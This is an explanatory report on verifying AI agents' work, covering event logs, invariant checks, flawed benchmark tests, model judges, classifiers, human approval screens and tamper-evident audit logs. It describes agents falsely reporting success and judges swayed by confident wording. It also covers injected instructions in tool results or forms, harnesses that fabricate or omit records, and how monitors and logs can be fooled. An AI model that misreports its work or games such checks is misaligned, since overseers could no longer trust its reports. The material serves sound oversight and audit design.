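The best evidence from real use comes from OpenHands, whose developers ran the old and new versions side by side for 15 days. The new version had 61% fewer errors caused by the system itself. Most of the old errors came from failed connections between the agent and the separate service that ran its tools. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to running the agent and that service together, so it is weak evidence for the event log.

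The log adds little delay compared with a model call, which typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, replay took 18.9 milliseconds and full recovery after a crash took 32.1 (the paper's text gives recovery as under 20, which fits only the replay). At the same rate, replaying a million events would take about 53 seconds, so a system with logs that long would need to save intermediate states. The new design also did no visible harm to the agent's abilities, since Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0% of the tasks on a coding benchmark in both versions.

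Compaction can make a model-written summary the authoritative record of what the model was told. OpenHands stores each summary as an event in its log and uses it in the model's prompt in place of the events it covers. The original events remain in the log, but if the summary omits an instruction, such as one to leave the billing module alone, the model no longer sees that instruction in its prompt.

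One of OpenHands' built-in security options also depends on a model's judgement. A language model rates the risk of each tool call, and fixed code uses the rating to decide whether the user has to confirm the call. The code works as designed even if the rating is wrong.

#### L3M

L3M has the strictest rule about writing to the log. Model replies, finished tools and incoming messages can only add signals to a queue. The sequencer takes signals from the queue, adds those that are consistent with the log to it, then computes what should happen next and records that too. It starts a tool or model call only after recording it, so if a crash interrupts the action, the log already lists it. The sequencer adds entries using compare-and-swap, so a second writer causes a conflict instead of mixing its entries with the first writer's. Compare-and-swap doesn't show that a model based its proposal on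 the latest state, so the shop also needs a version number in the proposal.

Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of L3M's checks, including that a sub-agent never starts with more permissions than its parent can give. Even this unusually careful gate is only partly verified, because the proofs cover individual checks rather than the whole system and assume that the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and some other software work correctly.

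Each system in the benchmark ran on Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks when it could use a command line and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects it could undo or had limited in advance. The restricted tools account for this difference, not the log. Claude Code solved 59.5%, and its lead over L3M is harder to explain. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M, and they chose tasks that Claude Code typically finished within an hour, which may have favoured Claude Code.

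L3M uses fixed code to compute the model's view from the log. But the log includes the model's own messages, and summaries stand in for older messages, as they do in OpenHands. Storing a summary in the log means that replay always produces the same prompt, but it doesn't make the summary more accurate.

#### Keeping important facts out of the summary

A harness can reduce this problem by handling facts that have consequences separately. For order 4471, code would compute the refund status from the log and add it to every prompt, whatever the summary contains. The model could still use the summary for less important things, such as the conversation's tone. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a later paper in the ESAA series, takes a similar approach to agents' memory of conversations. It starts from a log of who produced which event and treats generated wikis and search indexes as projections that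 developers may add later.

### What a valid event can still get wrong

A validator enforces only the rules coded into it. If the shop's refund policy allows returns for 14 days but no programmer has added that limit to the validator, a refund proposed on day 40 will pass. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for L3M. Its proofs cover what a tool call can do, but not whether the model should have made the call or whether a change to a program is correct.

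An event can also follow every rule and still contain a false statement. The writer can prevent some of these events by accepting each type only from a particular source. For example, it could accept receipts only from the payment provider's connection and approvals only from the page where the manager logs in. The planner then couldn't create a receipt, even if it reported that it had paid the customer.

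This doesn't work for event 7, because the intake model's job is to interpret an email. But the writer can still record "The intake model read the email as a request for both items", which is true even if the model misread it, instead of "The customer requested a refund for both items", which may be false. The first wording also marks the event as an interpretation for later steps. The validator could then require the customer's confirmation before it accepts a proposal based on such an event.

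Suppose the shop has no such rule, and the customer wanted to return only the $120 jacket. The validator correctly adds up two prices, the manager approves the total, and the provider pays $245. The log, the order database and the provider's ledger all agree, and every replay produces the same $245. The shop has refunded $125 for an item the customer meant to keep, and its only evidence of the mistake is the original email.

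## What can check the result without becoming the next unverified authority?

Suppose the shop wants to catch mistakes like the refund for an item the customer meant to keep. It adds a second language model, a *judge*, that reads each finished case and decides whether the agent did what the customer asked. If the judge approves, the ticketing software closes the case. The judge, which nobody has checked, therefore holds the authoritative record of whether the task is done.

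A third model could check the second, but then closing the case would depend on the third model's unchecked output. This regress stops when a check depends on something the agent didn't write, such as the payment provider's ledger or the customer's email. Such a check can still be wrong, but its errors have different causes from the agent's, so both are less likely to be wrong about the same case.

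A *deterministic check* is fixed code that calls no model and gives the same answer for the same input, while a *model-based check* takes its verdict from a language model. If a deterministic check only looks at whether the agent has set an order's status to "refunded", the agent still decides the outcome.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) addresses a version of this problem using the example of a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. Any of these steps can damage the file. The designer could add a safeguard to each step, but would have to anticipate every fault, including bugs in software that other people wrote.

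The alternative is a single check at the end. After computer B has written the file, it reads the copy back from its disk and computes a *checksum*, a short number that almost certainly changes if the contents do. Computer A compares this number with the checksum of the original and treats the transfer as complete only if the two match. This check covers every step, so nobody needs to know which one might fail.

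A fault at M.I.T. shows what can happen without a check on the final result. Gateway computers connected the university's local networks, and the software verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway to the next. Programmers therefore assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

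The chain of messages about order 4471 has the same weakness. Code could confirm that the summariser copied the planner's message correctly, and that the planner copied the sub-agent's. Both checks would pass and the closing note would still be wrong, so the shop has to read the ledger after the last step.

Confirmation messages need similar care. Saltzer and colleagues describe how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Likewise, a payment service that replies "request received" has not confirmed that it moved any money.

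Checks along the way still save work. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Without earlier checks, the program would resend long files repeatedly. An agent on a long task also benefits from finding an error at step 3 instead of step 200. The earlier checks can be imperfect as long as the final one remains.

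The file transfer has an exact original to compare with the result, but the refund doesn't. A checker can confirm from the ledger that the shop refunded $245, but needs the customer's email to determine whether the shop should have. An end-to-end check of the whole task would have to compare the refund with the request, which a checksum can't do.

### Seven checks and what each depends on

The checks below are listed roughly from least to most dependent on text the agent wrote. Human review comes last because it can depend on that text entirely or not at all.

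| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state again after a write | A change that never took effect, even if a tool confirmed it | A wrong change that did take effect | Whoever controls the service that stores the state |
| Reconciliation with an independent ledger | Any difference between the two records | An error that both records contain | Anyone who can write to both |
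| Invariants | A state that breaks a written rule | A mistake that breaks no rule | Whoever writes the rules |
| Tests | Wrong behaviour in the cases tested | Behaviour that nobody thought to test | The test's author, and an agent that can edit the tests or has seen the answers |
| Trained classifier | Runs that resemble known failures | New kinds of failure | The agent, through its wording, and whoever labelled the examples |
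| Model judge | Some problems that need interpretation | Many false claims of success | The agent, through any text that the judge reads |
| Human review | Anything visible in the evidence on the screen | Anything that the screen leaves out | Whoever, or whatever, prepares the screen |

Reading the state again often takes the least work of these checks. It would have exposed the forged confirmations in the browser experiment by Yin and colleagues. The second read has to query the service that holds the state, because a copy saved in the harness could contain the same mistake. It may also have to wait, since a provider might take a few minutes to post a payment.

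Reconciliation compares two complete sets of records, for example every refund in the shop's log with every refund in the provider's ledger. It can find discrepancies that checking individual tasks would miss, such as a payment with no matching order. But the two records must have separate origins. If the shop's order database copies its refund status from the ledger every night, the two will agree even when the ledger is wrong.

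### What a proof about invariants guarantees

An *invariant* is a rule that must hold in every state of the system, such as "refunds on an order never exceed its total". Several agents can break an invariant together even if each one obeys it individually. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits within the budget, but together they cost $105,000. If both agents check the budget before either spends, both purchases go through.

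Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, sends every proposal to a *meta-agent*. Despite its name, this is a fixed checklist of invariants that calls no model. It handles one proposal at a time. Given the current state s and a proposed action a at time t, it computes a candidate state

ŝ = apply(s, a, t)

and commits it only if ŝ satisfies every invariant. Whichever purchase comes second therefore fails the check.

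Sterling proves two main theorems about this design:

- *Invariant preservation*: if the starting state satisfies all the invariants, so does every state that the system can reach.
- *Audit log integrity*: each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds entries, and no step changes an old one. An entry gives the action, the time, and whether the meta-agent approved the proposal, rejected it or passed it to a human. If it did not approve, the entry also names the first invariant that failed.

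The proof of the first theorem assumes that the starting state satisfies the invariants. Only an approval can change the state, and the meta-agent checks each candidate before approving it, so each new state satisfies the invariants too. This holds even if an attacker controls all the agents. It also holds if the code that applies changes has a bug, because the meta-agent checks the resulting state.

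The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The invariants must express the real policy, just as the rules in the shop's validator must.
- The harness must record outside events, such as payments, correctly.
- The running software must match the mathematical description. Sterling warns that real software has bugs, and recommends a separate layer that watches for the behaviour the proofs rule out.
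- Any human supervisor must also respect the invariants. Sterling's extended design lets the supervisor approve a change that breaks one, and the first theorem then no longer applies.

Invariants are also limited to checking the candidate state and cannot refer to the previous one. To enforce the rule that the amount refunded never goes down, the shop would have to store the earlier amount in the state.

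Both theorems concern safety, meaning that certain bad things never happen, so a system that rejected every proposal would satisfy them. They also would not have prevented the refund based on the misread email, because the refund broke no written rule.

Sterling estimates that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and reports finding errors in earlier versions. Readers can follow each step of the proofs without relying on whoever wrote it, and the main argument has only a few steps. If they had to take the proofs on trust, the model's role and the earlier errors would be a serious objection.

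### When the tests are wrong

Programmers usually check an agent's code by running tests on it. A test is deterministic and examines the program itself, so an agent can't pass simply by claiming success. But whoever writes the test can make mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests then determine whether its change is correct. The benchmark's creators chose the problems with unusual care from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts.

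Even so, many of the tests were faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
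- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs together. The description covered one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. Choosing problems this way also favoured finding tests that are too strict, because those make models fail. Tests that are too lenient are the greater danger for anyone worried about false success, but they let wrong solutions pass, so most of the affected problems would be among the 362 that the engineers did not review.

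A pass can also be misleading when the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes, so its pass was partly due to memory rather than its ability to solve the problem.

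OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

Tests are still useful despite these audits, because engineers can examine a faulty test, agree on what is wrong and correct it for every later run. But a team should try a new check on results it already knows to be right or wrong, including some that are correct in an unexpected way. When a test rejects an agent's work, the harness should record the test's version in case the test turns out to be at fault.

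### Why model judges miss false success

A model judge can handle questions that no fixed rule covers. Teams also use judges to decide whether an agent finished its task, but the evidence on that use is poor.

Advani had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini judge 295 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, each under five different prompts. One prompt included the full transcript, and another left out the agent's closing message. A third removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. A fourth gave the judge a checklist, and a fifth told it to work through the run turn by turn.

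The study measures the judges' performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a judge scores every run by how likely it is to have failed, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.640. GPT-4o scored 0.488 with the full transcript, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the benchmark's specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, did not help much. Sonnet scored 0.632 with it, so a lack of information about the task can't be the main problem.

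Part of the explanation is that the judges treated confident language as evidence. When a failed agent wrote something like "your refund has been processed", three of the judges gave it an average failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than they gave agents that admitted failure. Some difference is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure. But a false success ends with the same kind of message as a real one.

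Wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Judges also did badly on runs from AppWorld, where they had to tell false successes from admitted failures using only a list of the agent's calls to other software. The best score was 0.537. Advani concludes that the judges took a longer and more complicated series of calls as a sign of completion. Reminding the judges that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change helped GPT-4o but made Sonnet do worse.

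The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. Newer judges would still depend on the transcript unless the harness let them query the database. For a refund, fixed code can make that query and compare the amounts, so a judge adds little. A judge could be more useful for comparing the customer's email with the proposed refund, which code can't do.

### A text classifier that works better, up to a point

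A much simpler program did better than the judges. Advani trained a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. It counts words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and learns which combinations tend to occur in false successes. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

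The classifier has no more access to the database than the judges do. It does better because its training examples came with correct answers, so it could learn how false successes differ from real ones in this benchmark. What it learned carries over poorly to other domains. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.66 to 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.83. The shop would need its own examples, and it could label them only by comparing agents' claims with the ledger.

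If the classifier flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. Out of 1,000 runs, the classifier would flag 100, of which 50 would be false successes, and it would miss about 19 others. It can therefore help staff decide which cases to examine first, but it can't prove that any one refund went through.

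Advani also reports that the best judge found only 13% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. The 13% makes the judge look worse than it is, because the judge's precision figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the sample were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of those runs couldn't find much more than a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is the better comparison.

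An agent's wording can influence both methods. When GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style, the classifier's verdict changed in 10 cases. For each of two judges, the verdict changed in 11 of 45 cases. The agents in the study had no reason to evade the classifier, but a developer who trained an agent to avoid being flagged might get more persuasive messages instead of more completed refunds.

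### What 1,000 tasks look like with one judge

To see how much a mediocre judge helps, suppose agents report that they have completed 1,000 tasks, and 100 of those reports are false. The judge catches half of the false reports and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 true ones.

The judge flags 50 false successes and 90 sound tasks. It accepts the other 50 false successes and 810 sound tasks, so 5.8% of the 860 accepted tasks are false successes, compared with 10% without a judge. The label "verified" might make people less likely to look for the remaining errors.

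This imaginary judge is better than any in the study. A yes-or-no judge with these error rates would have an AUROC of 0.70.

### Adding a second judge

Suppose the shop adds a second judge with the same error rates and accepts a task only if both approve. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make mistakes on the same tasks.

| Second judge | Tasks accepted | False successes among them | Share |
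|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Errors unrelated to the first judge's | 754 | 25 | 3.3% |
| Errors correlated at 0.39 | about 795 | about 35 | 4.4% |
| Exactly the same errors | 860 | 50 | 5.8% |

In the second row, each judge misses half of the false successes independently of the other, so a quarter get past both (0.5 × 0.5). In the last row, the second judge approves whatever the first one approved. The shop pays twice as much for the same result as with one judge, and the judges' agreement looks like confirmation.

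The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine models from seven families of models. (A correlation of 0 means that the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items.) With that correlation, the chance that both judges miss a false success is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35.

Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the formula is

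n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

The models in this experiment had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. So 0.39 is only a rough guide for judges of agents' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect with ten judges that compared models' responses. Their votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

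The shop's second check should therefore use different evidence, which matters more than using a different model. A confident closing message can mislead two judges if both read it, but it doesn't change the result of a ledger query. The shop could require a matching ledger entry before it closes any refund case, and use a judge only to raise additional objections.

### What the human approver needs to see

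Human approval, often treated as the final check, can miss a mistake when the approver sees only a model's summary. Suppose the manager's screen for order 4471 shows only this: "Customer is returning both items. Total $245. Within policy. Approve?" The manager can check the arithmetic and knows the policy, but can't tell that the customer wanted to return only the jacket. Clicking "approve" would add human approval to the intake model's mistake.

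TechTarget, a trade publication, discusses this problem in hiring, where software may interview candidates, summarise their answers and score them before a recruiter chooses. The recruiter still decides but may never see the candidates' original answers. The article distinguishes an *audit trail*, which shows that somebody approved an action, from a *decision trail*, which also shows what evidence existed, what the software did with it and what the reviewer saw. The article makes an argument but doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors when they see only summaries.

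For order 4471, the approval page should contain:

- The exact action that will follow, which is a refund of $245 for two named items, with the amount computed by code.
- The customer's original email, next to the intake model's reading of it. A label should identify the reading as a model's interpretation.
- The amount already refunded according to the provider's ledger, and the time of that query.
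- The rule that requires approval, in this case the $200 limit.
- Any check that failed or could not run, and any objection from a judge.

Ordinary code should assemble this page, because a model that chooses the evidence can leave out the part that matters. This is easy with one short email but harder with a thread of forty messages, because the manager won't read them all and some have to be left out. The harness could always include the customer's first and latest messages in full, let a model suggest others, and link to the whole thread. It should also save the page with the approval, so that anyone who investigates the refund later can see what the manager was shown.

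The evidence must also be current when the manager decides. In Sterling's design, all activity stops while a human considers a case, so the state can't change. The shop would only need to pause work on that one order, or recheck the order's version after the approval.

Reviewers have limited attention, too. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the judge sends 140 cases to a person, and 90 of them are fine. After a few dozen false alarms, the reviewer may start approving cases without reading them, and TechTarget warns that review can become a rubber stamp. The shop could measure this by occasionally inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also reduce the load by having code settle whatever can be looked up in the ledger, so that people see only the questions that need judgement. On order 4471, a manager who reads "the jacket was too small" next to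 "refund both items" can ask the customer which items they are returning before issuing a refund.

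## What can an audit log prove, and what can it not?

Suppose the manager had approved the refund on order 4471 without asking the customer anything, and the shop had paid $245. Two months later, an accountant notices that the warehouse received only the jacket and wants to know why the shop refunded both items. Nobody remembers the case, so she has to rely on the *audit log*, a chronological record of what the system did.

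How much she can learn from it depends on four properties:

- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them.
- *Completeness*: no event that belongs in the log is missing.
- *Accuracy*: each entry matches the event it describes.
- *Sufficiency*: the entries contain enough to explain the outcome.

A log can have some of these properties and lack others. If the log for order 4471 correctly lists the proposal, the approval and the payment but was never meant to include the customer's email, it has every property except sufficiency. The accountant can see from it that the shop followed its procedure, but not that the intake model misread the email.

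### A hash chain with three entries

The usual protection for integrity is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ),

where H is the standard hash function SHA-256, n is the entry's number and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, so the example below uses invented short ones.

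| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves a refund of $245 | 0000 | 8f3a |
| 2 | Provider confirms a payment of $245 | 8f3a | c17e |
| 3 | Warehouse receives one item, the jacket | c17e | 52d9 |

If someone changes the amount in entry 1 to $120, an auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets something other than 8f3a. Replacing the hash as well doesn't hide the change, because entry 2 still contains the old one. The person has to recompute every later hash too.

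The owner of the log can do that in well under a second, because the formula is public. Deleting the last entry is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system that screens agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the shop deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still pass every check, and the accountant has no sign that the second item never came back. Adding a secret key to the formula would stop an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key, but it wouldn't stop the owner, who has both the key and write access.

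### What an outside witness adds

A *witness* is someone outside the owner's control who regularly stores the log's entry count and latest hash. Suppose the witness has stored "3 entries, 52d9". If the shop then deletes entry 3, the log is one entry short. If it deletes entry 1 and rebuilds the chain, the final hash changes, even if it adds a harmless entry to restore the count. When the log has grown to 500 entries, the auditor can use the stored count to see that 52d9 belongs to entry 3. The witness doesn't need to see any customer data.

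Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source logging package that works this way. Its developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund it by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial reason to stress the need for one. But the work on aiAuthZ and BioFirewall, neither of which runs such a service, also concludes that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a full rewrite of the log.

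If the shop sends the witness a hash once a day, the shop has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. The witness must also be independent, since a log run by the shop's own staff still requires the auditor to trust the shop, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different auditors. To prevent this, *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

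None of this helps with an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a hash chain and can publish its hashes on a public blockchain, but it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### Who should write the entries

A hash chain preserves entries whether or not they are true, so a log's accuracy depends on the component that writes it. A log written by a model would contain the same errors as the model's completion messages, whereas harness code can copy each tool call and result without interpreting them.

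The harness also has to determine for itself where a result came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of text, imitating a statement of origin, made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to link each result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims of origin inside the result.

TechTarget's guide *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends logging the "model reasoning" behind each decision. The harness can accurately record the explanation a model generated, but the entry doesn't establish that the explanation describes what actually caused the decision.

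Harness code makes mistakes too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made its harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness had left out a reply from the model in 14 of them and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

The researchers also found a fault that nobody had planted. The harness of SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Such gaps were uncommon overall. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but a reader had no way to tell which records were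 affected.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the records that the researchers had altered in one place, and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The alterations were subtle because the researchers kept refining them until a strong model could no longer pick out the altered copy with both side by side.

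### Comparing two independent records

Dai and colleagues propose a second record, a ledger that the harness can't write to. A program between the harness and the model copies every request and reply, and another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Fixed code then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and any entry in that record with no match in the ledger was fabricated or altered.

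In the cleanest test, where the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. It flagged only one after they added more exceptions, some of which they wrote after seeing those records. All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less, so the false-alarm rate on longer tasks is unknown.

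The ledger has to record actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the record received it, so the copied messages contained the same false result. The process log still had the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite that as well. For one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could use such copies to check the messages against an outside source, but not to check what the agent did to files.

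Few companies could do this comparison today. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. An easier, partial measure is to number the messages on each channel, as in *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems. A missing message then leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only on recorded channels, so an agent that had the payment password and contacted the provider directly would leave no gap.

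The shop has a second record of payments in the provider's ledger, but no second record of the warehouse's count of returned items, so a careless entry in that count could go unnoticed.

### One exception can disprove a claim

Companies make general claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that such a claim can be checked only if it specifies, before anyone looks at the evidence, the exact policy, the period and actions covered, which records would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

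In a constructed example, a firm's policy for March requires a person's approval for each external email with an attachment. The approval must name the recipient and the attachment, and a separate authorisation server must record it. The auditor has that server's log, the agent's own log and the log of the mail gateway, and looks at four emails:

- For one email, all three logs agree. It met the policy.
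- For another, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had clicked "confirm", but the server's complete log contains no approval. This email broke the policy, so the claim about March is false.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. The verdict is *undecidable*, because the approval may have existed.
- The gateway delivered a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, although the log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

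A single well-documented exception disproves the claim that every email was approved, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no email is missing. Zhao proves that the agent's log alone can never provide that evidence. In one possible version of March, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so any procedure that reads only the log must give the same result for both. If it confirms the claim, it is wrong about the second version. Signatures and witnesses don't change this, because they would be identical too.

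The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never records ones that didn't happen. The false sentences in the aider experiment show that a harness can do both, so a real log may prove even less than the proof allows.

### Logs that describe the state and logs that define it

An audit log describes a state that the system stores somewhere else, whereas the event log in the propose, validate and commit design defines the state, because code computes the state from it.

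A missing entry is easier to notice in an event log than in an audit log. If the provider's receipt for order 4471 never enters an audit log, the order database is still correct, and nobody notices until an investigation. If the receipt never enters the event log, the order stays at "payment requested" and somebody soon has to find out why. Everyday use therefore reveals some gaps in an event log, but a missing customer complaint might not delay anything and so could go unnoticed. A false entry does more harm in an event log, because later steps act on it.

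Even an event log only describes what happened to the money, so the accountant should still compare it with the provider's ledger.

### Recording every transfer of state

Most agent logs list model calls and tool calls but leave out much of what happens in between, such as a summary that drops an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a hash-chained entry whenever state moves from one store to another, and they identify eight such transfers. A few of their checks need a language model, and the rest are deterministic.

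| Transfer | What the harness records | What needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (a result enters the context) | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, content hash, the tool call behind it | Nothing |
| Context assembly (rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt) | Hashes of each, and which written rules have a matching control in code | Nothing |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, link to the full transcript | Checking whether a reworded constraint survived |
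| Memory write | Sources, writer, authority label, result of any verification | Choosing the authority label |
| Consolidation | Sources, authority label, entries replaced or revoked | Choosing the authority label |
| Action | Tool, arguments, inputs, the approval and how often the agent has used it, time | Predicting effects in advance, if the harness does so |
| Rollback | Identifiers of the restored versions, effects that have already happened | Nothing |
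| Delegation | Task, inputs and permissions passed to the sub-agent, its result | Nothing |

Checking whether a memory is true is a separate problem. Fixed code can do this if a suitable test exists, as it often does for programs, but Shah and Kathrotia leave the question open for web and office tasks.

When a check needs a model, they recommend storing its prompt and output so an auditor can examine them later. They also limit the model's role. After a compaction, for example, a model checks whether the summary still includes each constraint on a saved list, and fixed code then blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing.

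Transfer records improve on an ordinary log mainly by linking entries. For the agent that issued store credit because of a line in a courier's form, a tool log contains the call that read the form and, a month later, the call that issued the credit, but nothing that connects them. With transfer records, an engineer can start from the credit, find the memory entry among its inputs, and follow that entry's source identifier to the form.

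### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal, and the other half contained faults from six families, with 20 runs per family. The faults included instructions hidden in tool results, constraints lost in compaction, and approvals that an agent reused after a rollback. They compared their records with standard lifecycle traces in the OpenTelemetry format and with a log of tool calls only.

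| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs with the right step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The deterministic checks detected 110 of the 120 faults. In the ten they missed, a summary had lost a constraint in paraphrasing but kept every identifier. Adding model-based checks raised the total detected to 118.

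The deterministic work took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These figures exclude the model-based checks, which each add a model call that may take seconds.

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the detection rates don't measure performance in the field. The other two formats also lack fields needed to detect several of the faults. For example, a log that doesn't record approvals can't reveal that an agent used one twice. The test does show that the fields are sufficient to detect these six kinds of fault and that fixed code can do most of the checking, but not how often such faults occur in real systems or how many others the records would miss. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true rate could still be two or three per cent.

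The design also assumes that the harness is sound and that the operator doesn't rewrite the log. An outside auditor can't assume either, and would still need a witness and an independent record.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

It is hard to find the step that caused a failure from ordinary logs, a task known as *failure attribution*. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. That figure can't be compared directly with the 98.3% in their own test, because each fault in that test had a known starting point and the records were built around such faults.

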